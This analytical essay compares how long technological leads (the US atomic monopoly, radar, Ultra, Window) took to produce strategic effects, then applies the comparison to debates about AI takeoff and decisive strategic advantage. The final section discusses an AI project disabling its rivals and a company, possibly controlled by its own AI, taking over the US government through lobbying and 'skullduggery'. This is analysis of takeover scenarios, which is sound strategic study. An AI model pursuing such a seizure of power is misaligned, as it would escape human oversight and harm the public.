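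The little that Congress heard could be misleading. In February 1948 Lilienthal told a House committee in secret that there was "an adequate supply", according to members quoted in the Ashburton Guardian's *Atomic Bombs* (1948). Eleven months earlier the commission had endorsed a statement to the president that the supply was not adequate. Secrecy may have had one benefit, since Soviet leaders were probably more afraid of an unknown number of bombs than they would have been of 13. But it also made the shortage harder for American officials to notice and correct.

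The armed forces had no bombs in their possession because Truman had assigned them all to the commission. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) describes the military's attempt to get them back. On July 21, 1948, the secretary of defense, James Forrestal, argued that divided control could cause confusion and delay in a surprise attack, and that crews needed to handle a weapon before using it. Lilienthal replied that only the commission had the expertise to look after the bombs safely, and that civilian control was a matter of principle. Truman told the meeting that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Two days later he told his cabinet that he had refused the request.

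Until September 1948, the government also had no policy on when it would use the bomb or who would decide. The National Security Council then gave the decision to the president and said the military should plan for the possibility that he would approve its use. Truman did not give the military complete bombs until April 1951, during the Korean War, when he released nine.

In an emergency, transferring custody of the bombs would probably have taken less time than assembling and transporting them. By the autumn of 1948 the Air Force and the commission had a plan for the transfer. Storage facilities planned for Britain were expected to save ten days, which gives some idea of how long the other preparations took.

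### The Berlin blockade

The meeting about custody took place during the best test of whether the atomic monopoly gave the United States coercive power. On June 24, 1948, the Soviet Union cut all surface traffic from the west into Berlin. The wartime allies had divided the city among themselves, although it lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. *The Formative Years, 1947-1950*, historian Steven Rearden's book for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, covers the American response.

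Within four days Truman approved sending B-29s to Germany. One group arrived in early July, and two more went to England later that month. B-29s had bombed Hiroshima, but the ones sent to Europe could not carry atomic bombs. All the aircraft that could belonged to the 509th, which stayed in the United States on 24-hour alert. Besides impressing the Soviets, Forrestal wanted to get bombers into England before the British changed their minds, so that the bombers would become "an accepted fixture".

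General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Germany, wanted to send armed convoys through to Berlin. He thought the Soviets were bluffing and put the risk of war at one in four. His superiors refused. General Omar Bradley, the army's chief of staff, warned that the United States was not prepared to meet a strong Soviet reaction, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, would consider convoys only as a last resort.

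Truman chose to supply the city by air instead, which weakened the atomic threat. Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, objected that the airlift would tie up most of the transport aircraft needed for a bombing campaign and put them where an enemy could easily destroy them. After negotiations broke down in September, Truman wrote in his diary that he had "a terrible feeling" that war was very close.

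The Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949, after almost 11 months. The bomb may help explain why Soviet forces did not interfere with the airlift after July 1948, but shooting down unarmed transports would have risked war with the United States even without the bomb. The success of the airlift and a Western counter-blockade of eastern Germany better explain why the Soviets gave up.

The monopoly's failures are clearer. It did not deter the Soviet Union from starting the blockade or make American leaders confident enough to send a column of trucks. An earlier, cruder attempt to exploit it had gone no better. At a reception in London in September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he might pull an atomic bomb from his hip pocket. Molotov responded with jokes of his own, according to *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*.

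### What planners expected an atomic offensive to achieve

In October 1948 Forrestal asked the Joint Chiefs whether American bombers could get through Soviet defenses, and what their bombs would achieve if they did. Officers from all three services, led by Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force, answered the second question in May 1949 in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949). The report examined TROJAN, a war plan under which bombers would strike 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days. Historians put the number of bombs in the plan at 133.

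The committee assumed that every bomb would reach its target area. It also assumed, as Harmon and colleagues specify in a passage missing from some copies, a "circular error" of 3,000 feet, meaning that half the bombs would land within that distance of their aiming points. On these generous terms it expected:

- a loss of 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity, which would not be permanent;
- up to 2.7 million deaths and 4 million other casualties;
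- severe damage to oil refining, with aviation fuel soon running short;
- no surrender, and no critical weakening of the Soviet leaders' control;
- no serious obstacle to the first Soviet advances into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East.

Soviet forces would have weakened later as fuel and equipment ran out. But the Soviet Union had recently lost roughly 27 million people fighting Germany without giving up, so the committee had good reason to doubt that a tenth as many deaths would make it surrender. The committee expected most Soviet citizens to become more willing to fight.

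The committee called the bomb the only way to do serious damage quickly, and recommended being ready to deliver as many as possible. The Air Force thought the committee's damage estimates were too low, because they left out fires and averaged the damage over all industry, when the bombers would concentrate on a few vital parts of it. Both complaints were reasonable, but the estimates also erred in the other direction by assuming that every bomb would arrive, which no air force could expect.

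Secrecy also weakened the planning. The Joint Intelligence Committee had predicted how far Soviet armies would advance, but nobody had told it the timing or scale of the planned atomic attacks, so it could not estimate how much the attacks would slow the advance.

The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, a new body of technical advisers to the Joint Chiefs, answered Forrestal's first question in early 1950. It predicted that the Air Force would lose 30 to 50% of its bombers, and found that the United States could carry out the planned offensive only in theory. The Air Force lacked secure overseas bases, transport aircraft, refueling capacity and stocks of fuel abroad, and knew little about Soviet air defenses. By 1950 the next war plan, OFFTACKLE, had raised the number of target areas to 123, but the bomber force had adequate information on only 60 of them.

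Truman heard these findings on January 23, 1950, almost five months after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. He had asked for an evaluation in April 1949, after an Air Force briefing. The secretary of defense received the Harmon report that July but, on his advisers' recommendation, did not show it to Truman while the second study was unfinished.

By the mid-1950s the expected effects were very different. A later WSEG study estimated that American atomic offensives would kill 60 million people in the Soviet bloc, although it too assumed that the bombers would deliver their weapons as planned. By then the United States had thousands of weapons, some of them hydrogen bombs, but the Soviet Union could retaliate.

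### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, four years and six weeks after the American test. The bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki, using designs passed on by Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project. Weeks before the test, the CIA had named mid-1953 as the most probable date. Groves had earlier suggested that the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years. American leaders therefore did not know how soon their monopoly would end, and had little reason to hurry production.

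The Soviet Union also had a production lag. *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council review of American strategy from April 1950, estimated that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 bombs by the middle of that year, 45 to 90 by mid-1952 and 70 to 135 by mid-1953. The standard later estimates, by Robert Norris and colleagues, are about 5 for 1950, 50 for 1952 and 120 for 1953. Soviet airmen first dropped an atomic bomb in a test in October 1951. The United States had passed 120 bombs by early 1949, so its lead in arsenals was closer to five years, compared with four years between the two countries' first tests.

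How long the United States could have exploited its monopoly depends on how many bombs it needed. It probably had the 133 required by TROJAN by about March 1949, five months before the Soviet test. It did not have the 400 that planners thought they needed until 1951, when the monopoly had already ended. But if the American advantage lasted until the Soviet Union could do comparable damage, the United States had at least two years from 1951 in which to exploit it with 400 bombs. These calculations ignore the shortages of aircraft, bases and intelligence.

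### An advantage declined, or one that never existed?

People who cite the atomic bomb in arguments about decisive advantages usually agree on the dates but disagree about what the United States could have done. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would be a decisive strategic advantage, while a two-year lead probably would not. He offered this as an impression and asked people who knew the history better to correct him.

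Christiano mainly examined how suddenly nuclear weapons overtook older ones. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy per kilogram than chemical ones, and no energy source fills the gap between them, so he thought the case for a sudden jump was much stronger than for any other technology. But the cost advantage arrived gradually. He estimated that, at about $25 million a bomb, nuclear weapons cost about as much as ordinary explosives for the same explosive power during the war, and probably for several years afterwards. Including development costs, the wartime bombs were roughly as expensive per death as firebombing. By 1950, with more than 100 bombs in stock, nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper.

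The stockpile figure is correct but on the low side. The United States had 299 bombs by mid-1950 and had probably passed 100 around the end of 1948. Two of the figures others gave in reply are less accurate, and both make the American position look weaker than it was. One person put the American stockpile at barely a dozen in 1948, which is about right for mid-1947, but the United States had 50 bombs by mid-1948. Another credited the Soviet Union with 300 to 400 warheads by 1953, around three times the standard estimate.

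Those who argue that the United States declined to use an advantage have good evidence that it was unwilling to. Truman told Lilienthal that he never wanted to order another atomic attack. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* attributes American restraint to ethical, political and normative limits.

The small stockpile was partly a choice. If the United States had met Groves's forecast for 1945 and then kept building seven bombs a month, it would have had the 133 bombs that the TROJAN war plan called for by about May 1947, more than two years before the Soviet test. The state of the Hanford reactors might have prevented this, but the United States did not try very hard. A government determined to dominate would also have kept its assembly teams together and converted more bombers.

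Even so, 133 bombs would not have been enough for domination if the Harmon report was right. The Soviet army could have answered by occupying much of Western Europe. The United States did not know where all the Soviet nuclear facilities were, so it could not have been sure of destroying them. To stop the Soviet Union from rebuilding them, it would have needed inspectors or troops across an enormous country. Some of Christiano's readers thought a threat against Moscow and the main industrial centers would have been enough to make the Soviet government accept such terms. Nobody can rule this out, but milder pressure over Berlin failed, which gives some reason to doubt it.

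A few prominent Americans wanted to attack before the Soviet Union had a large arsenal. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the implosion bomb, thought war was inevitable and preferred to fight it early. In an August 1950 speech, the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. The administration disowned the speech. The Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, General Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bomb sites within a week if ordered to.

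*NSC 68* had already considered preventive war and rejected it as both unlikely to work and wrong. It argued that a powerful American strike would probably not, by itself, make the Soviet government surrender or keep Soviet forces from dominating most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. The United States had well over 200 bombs at the time, and the Soviet Union had only a few. The military objection had been stronger in 1947, when the United States had 13. The United States therefore probably never had a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense during its monopoly, and even if it had, Truman would probably have refused to use it.

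## Comparing the cases: how long each stage took and why

The lag from a working capability to a strategic effect ranged from one month for the atomic bomb against Japan to at least 36 years for electric motors in American factories. The table leaves out steam because no single date marks when another country caught up with Britain.

| Capability | First worked | First used | First strategic effect | Rival matched or countered it | Lag to effect | Usable window | Main bottleneck |
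|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in American factories | about 1883 | about 1883 | 1919–1929 | late 1930s (Britain) | 36–46 years | about 10–20 years | Rebuilding factories |
| British air defense with radar | February 1935 | September 1939 | September 1940 | February 1944 | 5 years 7 months | 3 years 5 months | Building and organizing the system |
| Foil strips (Window) | late 1941 | July 1943 | none clear | end of 1943 | none (20 months to first use) | 5 months | Permission |
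| Magnetron radar against U-boats | February 1940 | early 1943 | May 1943 | late 1944 | 3 years 3 months | about 18 months | Designing and allocating complete sets |
| Ultra in the Atlantic | spring 1940 | early 1941 | second half of 1941 | February 1942 | 15–20 months | 2–7 months | Breaking the naval key |
| Atomic bomb against Japan | July 1945 | August 1945 | August 1945 | never | 1 month | no limit | Making uranium-235 and plutonium, before the test |
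| Atomic arsenal against the Soviet Union | July 1945 | never | none clear | August 1949 | at least 3 years 8 months | 5 months at most | Production and readiness |

Two cases had no clear strategic effect, so their windows start from a different point. That point is the first use for Window and about March 1949 for the atomic arsenal, when the United States probably had the 133 bombs its war plan required. The date for the magnetron comes from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which finds that Germany had largely closed the gap in radar by late 1944 but no longer had enough aircraft to carry the new sets.

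In the military cases, most of the delay came before the first use. Britain needed 55 months to put its radar system into service. Almost another year passed before Germany attacked, so no British bottleneck caused the last part of radar's lag. Magnetron radar took about three years to reach patrol aircraft, then only a few months to help drive the U-boats from the convoy routes. With factory motors, the whole lag came after the first use. An owner could buy one motor and run it the same week, whereas one radar station gave little protection without telephones, plotters and fighters.

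### How other dates change the results

Historians could reasonably choose different dates for several rows. If the Royal Navy would have prevented an invasion without the RAF, radar's first strategic effect moves to May 1943 and its lag grows to more than eight years. If the German switch to night bombing in September 1940 counts as the counter, radar had hardly any usable window. But by then Britain had what it needed, because bombers limited to night raids could not win control of the air for an invasion.

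Ultra's lag is about a month measured from the naval key in June 1941, and almost nine years measured from Rejewski's break in 1932. The length of its window also depends on how it is measured. The U-boats' new key cut off Britain's access to their messages after seven months at most, but Britain was reading them again from December 1942, and the Germans never found out. Over the whole war, Britain had roughly three years of useful access.

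Whether the United States had a window for using its atomic arsenal depends on which event is taken to have closed it. If it was the first Soviet test, the window closed 19 months before the United States had the 400 bombs its planners wanted. If the window stayed open until the Soviet Union had comparable striking power, it lasted at least two years after the United States reached 400 bombs.

In his thesis *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, Brow (2017), a US Air Force intelligence officer, also tried to measure how long such advantages last. He gives Britain about nine months for radar in 1940, a high estimate given that the daylight battle was over by the autumn. For nuclear weapons, he counts from the first American explosion to the first Soviet one, which measures the American lead but not the lag before the weapons could be used. This gives the United States a lead of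 four years with the atomic bomb and nine months with the hydrogen bomb, from November 1952 to August 1953.

The United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952, nine months before the Soviet test of August 1953. The American device was the size of a small building and no aircraft could carry it, so during those nine months the United States had no hydrogen bomb it could deliver. The Soviet device was a different design with less than a twentieth of the power, and the Soviet Union did not test a bomb of the American type until November 1955. It is therefore at least as defensible to put the American lead at three years as at nine months.

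### Cost and organizational change

Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory predicts who will benefit from a military innovation based on what it costs and how much an armed force must change to use it. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz judges cost by unit price and by whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military. An innovation demands more change if it disrupts what a force sees as its main task or threatens the standing of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force. High costs favor rich states and slow imitators. Large organizational changes are hardest for established forces, which gives newer ones a chance to overtake them.

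The aircraft carrier is Horowitz's main example. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but because it had the world's best battleship force, it wanted aircraft mainly to spot for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and realized that a carrier could serve as a mobile airfield and attack on its own. Japan's carriers struck Pearl Harbor 23 years after the British invention. For later adopters, buying the ships was not enough. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed, and Horowitz judged that China's navy was only starting to become competent after two decades of work.

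The example is a little oversimplified. The aircraft of 1918 were too weak to sink a battleship at sea, so some of those 23 years went into building better aircraft. Britain lost its lead in carriers, but the Royal Navy did eventually learn to attack from them. In May 1941, torpedo planes from the *Ark Royal* crippled the steering of the German battleship *Bismarck*.

Radar supports the part of the theory about organization, because Germany had more resources and better radar than Britain but benefited less. Brow measures national resources with an index based on each state's share of the world's military personnel, military spending, iron and steel production, energy use, population and urban population. Britain and Germany were nearly level in 1930, but by 1940 Germany scored 17.1% and Britain 9.4%. Cost was hardly an obstacle for either country, since all the radar equipment Britain had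 installed by the end of 1940 cost about as much as one battleship. Pilots' feelings about their work may have mattered more. The Luftwaffe general Ernst Udet reportedly said radar would "take all the fun out of flying" when an engineer explained that it could find aircraft at night or in fog.

The atomic bomb is a harder test for Horowitz's theory. It was extremely expensive, but Brow takes the theory to imply that it required little organizational change, because a state could run a nuclear arsenal outside its normal command structure. That fits the three weeks between the first nuclear test and Hiroshima, but not the situation in 1947, when the United States had 13 bombs and no trained teams ready to assemble them. The expense did not stop the Soviet Union for long either, although it had only 12% of the world total on Brow's index in 1946, compared with 38% for the United States at the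 end of the war. Stalin's government told its scientists not to worry about the cost, its spies supplied the design, and it tested a bomb within four years of the war's end.

Horowitz also expects commercial technologies to spread faster than purely military ones, since companies everywhere have a reason to copy them. The cases in the table give this little support. British factories did not match American ones in their use of electricity until the late 1930s, while Germany countered Window in five months. Fear of losing a war seems to have been a stronger motive than profit. The theory does not explain the delay in using Window, because the strips were cheap and bomber crews only had to throw them out of the aircraft.

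### Central direction, rivalry and secrecy

The Office of the Secretary of Defense puts more weight on how governments ran their programs. Its 2015 study of radar and atomic weapons concludes that central direction helps large technical efforts, and that excessive secrecy and rivalry between armed services hinder them.

Central direction explains when a capability first worked better than it explains how long the capability then took to have an effect. In 1939 the American committee on uranium got $6,000 from the army and achieved little. When a British committee reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible, the American committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, locked the report in his safe without showing it to anyone. The visiting physicist Mark Oliphant discovered this in August and told other American scientists about the British findings. One of them was Vannevar Bush, who ran a new office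 with authority over all government war science and reported directly to the president. In December 1942 Roosevelt approved $400 million for the bomb program's plants. Germany had spent about as much as the United States up to the winter of 1941–42, with similar results, but it then kept its program at laboratory scale.

This comparison cannot separate the effects of good direction from those of wealth. According to the study, the most important reason for Germany's failure was that it could not find such enormous resources in the middle of a long war. Central decisions could also be wrong, as when German officials steered radar research away from short waves.

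Leaders who directed programs successfully often paid for several approaches at once. The American bomb program pursued five ways of making its explosive material. The US Navy's engineering bureau secretly hired RCA to build a radar to compete with the navy laboratory's own, then tried both at sea in January 1939. The laboratory's set detected aircraft up to 48 miles away, while RCA's struggled to detect anything beyond five. In Britain, the Royal Navy insisted on a separate radar program in 1935 and had working sets on two ships by September 1938. Separate programs therefore did not have to cause delay, but they did in Germany and Japan because the services there withheld equipment and information from each other.

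Secrecy lengthened the lag in several cases. It delayed the use of Window, and Ultra's users often had to arrange a cover source before they could act. It also made equipment harder to maintain. The German navy kept radar manuals and circuit diagrams off some ships, and when the radar on the *Graf Spee* failed in October 1939, the crew needed a week to repair it. Britain sometimes relaxed its secrecy rules when speed mattered more. Hinsley notes that from July 11, 1942, it let staff in Cairo decrypt messages in one especially valuable Enigma key themselves.

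But secrecy also protected the period in which a capability could be used. In July 1940 the Luftwaffe's intelligence chief wrote a survey of British air capabilities that did not mention the radar network, according to Brow. The study's warning about "excessive" secrecy is sound but hard to apply, because officials usually learn only afterwards which secrets were worth keeping.

### Systems built in advance

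The shortest lags were short because most of what the capability needed already existed. The Army Air Forces had prepared aircraft, crews and a base before anyone tested an atomic bomb. The Admiralty was already directing convoys by radio when Bletchley broke the naval key, so losses fell the next month. The codebreakers' skill had been much the same the year before, when they broke German air force messages, but there was no such system for using those decrypts, and they achieved little for about ten months.

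British anti-aircraft gunners took longer to use radar well than Fighter Command did. Fighter Command was ready when the Battle of Britain began, helped by a plotting system that was older than radar. Army scientists had developed radar that could measure an aircraft's range, but nobody had worked out how to connect it to the guns, and the British had to improvise crude links during the first month of the battle. In the autumn of 1940, the gunners fired more than 6,000 shells for each aircraft they destroyed. The physicist Patrick Blackett and his colleagues then found a way to turn the radar plots into a smooth track that the guns could follow. With this method and better equipment, the figure fell to 3,195 in April 1941 and 1,830 by the spring of 1942.

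The Office of the Secretary of Defense blames the slow development of gun radar partly on the low standing of anti-aircraft artillery, but more on the War Office, which did not want scientists working closely with officers. Early preparation explains the length of the lags better than the other two explanations, but it partly depends on them, because a force is more likely to prepare if the new capability suits its existing work and its leaders let engineers and users work together.

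Preparing early also requires a correct guess about how people will use the capability. That guess was easy for the atomic bomb, because an air force that already bombed cities needed a modified aircraft and special training but no new idea of what bombers were for. The Royal Navy prepared for the aircraft carrier, but for the wrong use. Hardly any factory owner in 1883 could have guessed how motors would change factory layouts. Preparations can also decay, as the American bomb assembly teams did within two years of Hiroshima.

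### When to use a secret capability

Britain could have used Window long before it did, so the delay was mostly a choice. In principle, a state should use a secret capability when the gain from using it now exceeds the expected loss from exposing it. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, recommend judging that loss by how hard the capability would be to replace and how easily the adversary could counter it.

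In the 1980s, the United States hid one capability and revealed another. It hid CANOPY WING, an alleged program to disrupt Soviet military command by electronic means, because the program was hard to replace and easy to counter. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defense radio. The disclosure showed that Soviet leaders had lied. It gave up little, because other sources could supply similar intelligence and changing the radio procedures would have been slow and expensive for the Soviet Union.

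The choice can be written as a formula, though Green and Long do not give one. Let *G* be the gain from using the capability now and *F* the gain from using it later, if it still works. Let *p* be the chance that using it now leads the enemy to counter it before then, and *q* the chance that the enemy would find a counter anyway. The state should use it now if

$$G > p\,(1-q)\,F$$

Suppose a new jammer could save 100 aircraft this month or 300 in a major offensive next year, but using it now gives the enemy an 80% chance of developing a counter before the offensive. If the enemy would not find a counter otherwise, using the jammer now loses an expected 0.8 × 300 = 240 aircraft next year. That is more than the 100 it saves, so the state should wait. If there is a 70% chance (*q*) that the enemy will find a counter anyway, the expected loss falls to 0.8 × 0.3 × 300 = 72, and the state should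 use the jammer now. Using it now is the better choice when *q* is above about 58%.

The enemy might also copy the jammer. If it got the idea only from seeing the jammer used, and the state then lost 50 of its own aircraft to the copy, the expected loss would rise by 0.8 × 50 = 40. The total would be 112, again more than the gain from immediate use. Commanders considering Window feared this, though the Germans already had foil strips. *q* is usually the hardest value to estimate, because it depends on what the enemy already knows and is trying to hide.

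A state can sometimes avoid the choice. Green and Long describe how the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding it false details about how they worked. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter them. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's later article, Holmes (2020) agrees that a state can show what a weapon does without revealing its design. He adds that a weapon kept entirely secret may perform badly because its users have never practiced with it in realistic conditions, a drawback the formula omits. Green and Long report that some secret weapons appear in American war games only as "magic pixie dust", which players must trust to work without knowing what it is. Hiding a capability can therefore lengthen the lag both by postponing its use and by preventing the training that would make it effective.

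### Famous successes from one war

These cases are well documented largely because the technologies mattered, so they probably understate the usual lag. Suppose ten new capabilities work, but only five change the outcome of a war, each after two years. A historian who studied only those five would find a lag of two years, but a prediction that all ten would have an effect within two years would have been wrong for the other five. The states that led in the table's military rows also won their war, so readers may wrongly credit their success to everything they did differently from Germany and Japan.

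Radar, Ultra and the atomic bomb also come from the same war and involved many of the same people and institutions, so they are closer to a single case from wartime Britain and America than to three independent ones. Henry Tizard, for example, chaired the committee that launched British radar and later set up the one that found an atomic bomb feasible.

Urgency shortened the lags by bringing in money, staff and permission that would have taken far longer to get in peacetime. The US Air Force made much slower progress with its nuclear bombers in peacetime. Strategic Air Command, which ran them, was formed in 1946. It first bought equipment for refueling in the air in 1948 and began training with it in 1950. It did not get approval until 1955 for a plan to have a third of its bombers and tankers in the air within 15 minutes of an order.

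War also made rivals move faster, so a longer peacetime lag does not necessarily mean a shorter usable window. The United States was confident by 1984 that it led in stealth aircraft, and first used them in combat in Panama in 1989. In the 1991 Gulf War, stealth aircraft made up 2.5% of the force and attacked 31% of the first day's targets. Serbia shot one down in 1999, and Brow dates the end of the advantage to 2002, when Chinese and Russian defenses had begun to catch up. Counted from the Gulf War, the window lasted eight to 11 years, longer than any other military window in the table except the unlimited one against Japan. But the Soviet Union, the rival stealth was designed to defeat, collapsed in 1991, and the United States used the aircraft against much weaker countries.

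## How long a lead would be enough: the AI argument from 2014 to 2021

None of the leads in these cases was long enough for its holder to dominate the world. Writers who expect more from a lead in AI usually argue that AI could improve so quickly that a few months' head start would become an enormous advantage in ability.

Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence*. He compared the length of the takeoff, his term for AI's transition from roughly human ability to far beyond it, with the likely gap between rival projects. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before another has started. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and perhaps none will get far enough ahead to dictate to the rest.

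To estimate the distance between rivals, Bostrom dated six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important:

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
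| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

All six gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Bostrom therefore thought it highly unlikely that two projects would go through a fast takeoff at the same time. He acknowledged that the gaps depend on what counts as an equivalent capability. The Soviet Union was the first to test an intercontinental missile, in August 1957, but Bostrom counted deployment, which puts the United States four months ahead.

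A takeoff of about a year is harder to judge. In Bostrom's example, an AI takes nine months to reach the "crossover", the point where it contributes more to its own improvement than its developers and the outside world combined. It takes three more to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead reaches strong superintelligence while its rival is still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom concluded that the leader would then have a decisive strategic advantage and could disable the competing projects.

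The gap widens because a self-improving AI speeds up as it goes. Bostrom obtained its rate of improvement by dividing the design effort applied to the AI by the difficulty of improving it. In one of his illustrations, people supply a constant effort *c*, and improvements get easier as the AI's ability *I* rises, so its ability doubles every 18 months. Once the AI adds its own effort, equal to its ability, the rate becomes

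$$\frac{dI}{dt}=(c+I)\,I$$

The AI's ability doubles in the first 7.5 months after the crossover, where *I* = *c*, and reaches a thousand times its crossover level after about 18 months. By then, an identical project six months behind would have improved less than fourfold since its own crossover.

Early readers doubted that only one project would be speeding up. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace (2014) pointed out that most improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the world is improving about as fast as the project. Christiano added that even a thousandfold rise in productivity would leave a project with a billion-dollar budget smaller than the world's militaries. War also takes large investments in people and equipment. He thought a small project could gain a decisive advantage mainly through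 a sudden jump that surprised everyone else.

### A 30-year lead, compressed

By 2019 Christiano expected a "soft takeoff", one that is fast but continuous and spread over many projects. Kokotajlo had heard him describe it as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. People who shared this view often concluded that no project could dominate, because no project would innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's description but put the chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more. He argued as follows:

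1. In the industrial era, a state 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world.
2. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years is worth as much.
3. Technology projects commonly have leads of that length.
4. An AI project can keep such a lead for a few years by hoarding its ideas.

To compare armed forces from different years, Kokotajlo borrowed the Elo ratings used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above the entire world in 1910. He noted that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and that aircraft 30 years newer than their opponents would be limited in a dogfight only by how much ammunition they carried.

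These are good examples of new equipment beating old equipment, but they are weaker evidence about leads, because no great power was ever 30 years ahead of all the others. One of Kokotajlo's readers pointed out that when a new type of warship appeared, every country with good enough shipyards switched to it and the race started again.

Kokotajlo's case for hoarding depended on some things not speeding up. He thought leaks and spying would increase only a little, because people would still work in ordinary companies and governments. Investors would still tolerate years of losses, as the parent of the AI company DeepMind was doing at the time. One AI project also leaks far less than an entire economy, such as Britain's when it failed to keep its textile machinery at home.

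He imagined several leading companies "going quiet", with the first a year ahead until leaks cut its lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. This looks like a slip, because six months at 10 to 100 times the old speed is worth 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would match a 30-year lead only if progress ran at least 60 times faster.

### More ideas ahead, fewer months ahead

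Kokotajlo supported the claim about hoarding with a toy model of many projects that discover ideas. Each project can publish an idea or keep it private, and can use all the public ideas plus its own hoard. So the project with the largest hoard has the most ideas, even if the others together discover far more. If it also discovers slightly more than the runner-up, the gap keeps growing, and it grows faster if having more ideas speeds up discovery.

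But the model measures the gap in ideas, while the claim about a lead of 3 to 0.3 years measures it in time. Kokotajlo corrected this mistake in January 2021 in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. If everyone discovers ideas ten times faster, a leader must hoard ten times as many to stay the same number of years ahead.

If every project shares nothing, the leader can keep its lead in time, because its rival follows the same path at the same pace. Kokotajlo compared them to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway. If one enters the ramp three seconds before the other, it stays three seconds ahead, even as the distance between them grows.

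Public research changes the result. Kokotajlo considered a leader that finds 10% of its new ideas itself and takes 90% from public work. As an invented example, suppose each project gains 100 ideas a year and the leader is 300 ideas, or three years, ahead. Research then becomes ten times faster. The leader now gains 1,000 ideas a year, 900 from public work and 100 of its own. Its rival gains the same 900 and finds 90 itself. After a year the lead has grown to 310 ideas, but the rival, now gaining 990 a year, could gain that many in less than four months. Even if the rival had found nothing itself, it would be only about five months behind.

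One reader asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo thought it might, but his argument would still have failed. A 30-year lead at the old pace is 3,000 ideas, and a three-year lead at the new pace is about the same, but the leader in this example is only 310 ideas ahead.

Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough and that such leads are reasonably common, but he gave up the claim that a project could easily keep one. He wrote that staying three years ahead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the 20th century. In the discussion that followed, he said his corrected argument led to nearly the opposite conclusion, because a lead shrinks faster the more widely research is spread.

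His correction weakens Bostrom's example much less, because after the crossover an AI produces most of its progress itself and public research gives its rival little help. The dispute is therefore largely about how much of the relevant research one project would do. Kokotajlo guessed that doing 30% of it at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. The invented numbers give a less favorable result. If the leader finds 30% of its new ideas itself and the rival finds none, the lead falls to about ten months after a year and takes six years to return to three years. The leader would do better if its own discoveries sped up during that time.

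He still thought domination was probably "more likely this time around than it was in the past", because spying might not speed up as much as research. But ideas can leave a laboratory without spies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes researchers gossiping, changing employers and working out a rival's methods from public information. A breakthrough can also spread simply because other laboratories know it is possible.

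### States, companies and Germany in 1910

Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and he expected this to take less and less time as progress accelerated. He did not think a company could do the same. In his view, AI progress comes mostly from computing power, energy, data and other software, which a company has to buy. A company that sells its technology can pay for more of these, so one that keeps it all to itself would fall behind. To own more computing power than everyone else combined, a company would already need a large fraction of the world's spending, and he wrote that it would then be more like a coalition of states than a project.

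Kokotajlo replied that companies can live on investors' money for years, and that a government could tax a booming economy to fund a secret project. Another participant suggested that a company could sell AI services without revealing how they worked. These options would make hoarding more affordable, but a company would still have no army. Kokotajlo's main answer was that it would not need one. He imagined a company, possibly already controlled by its own AI, taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery".

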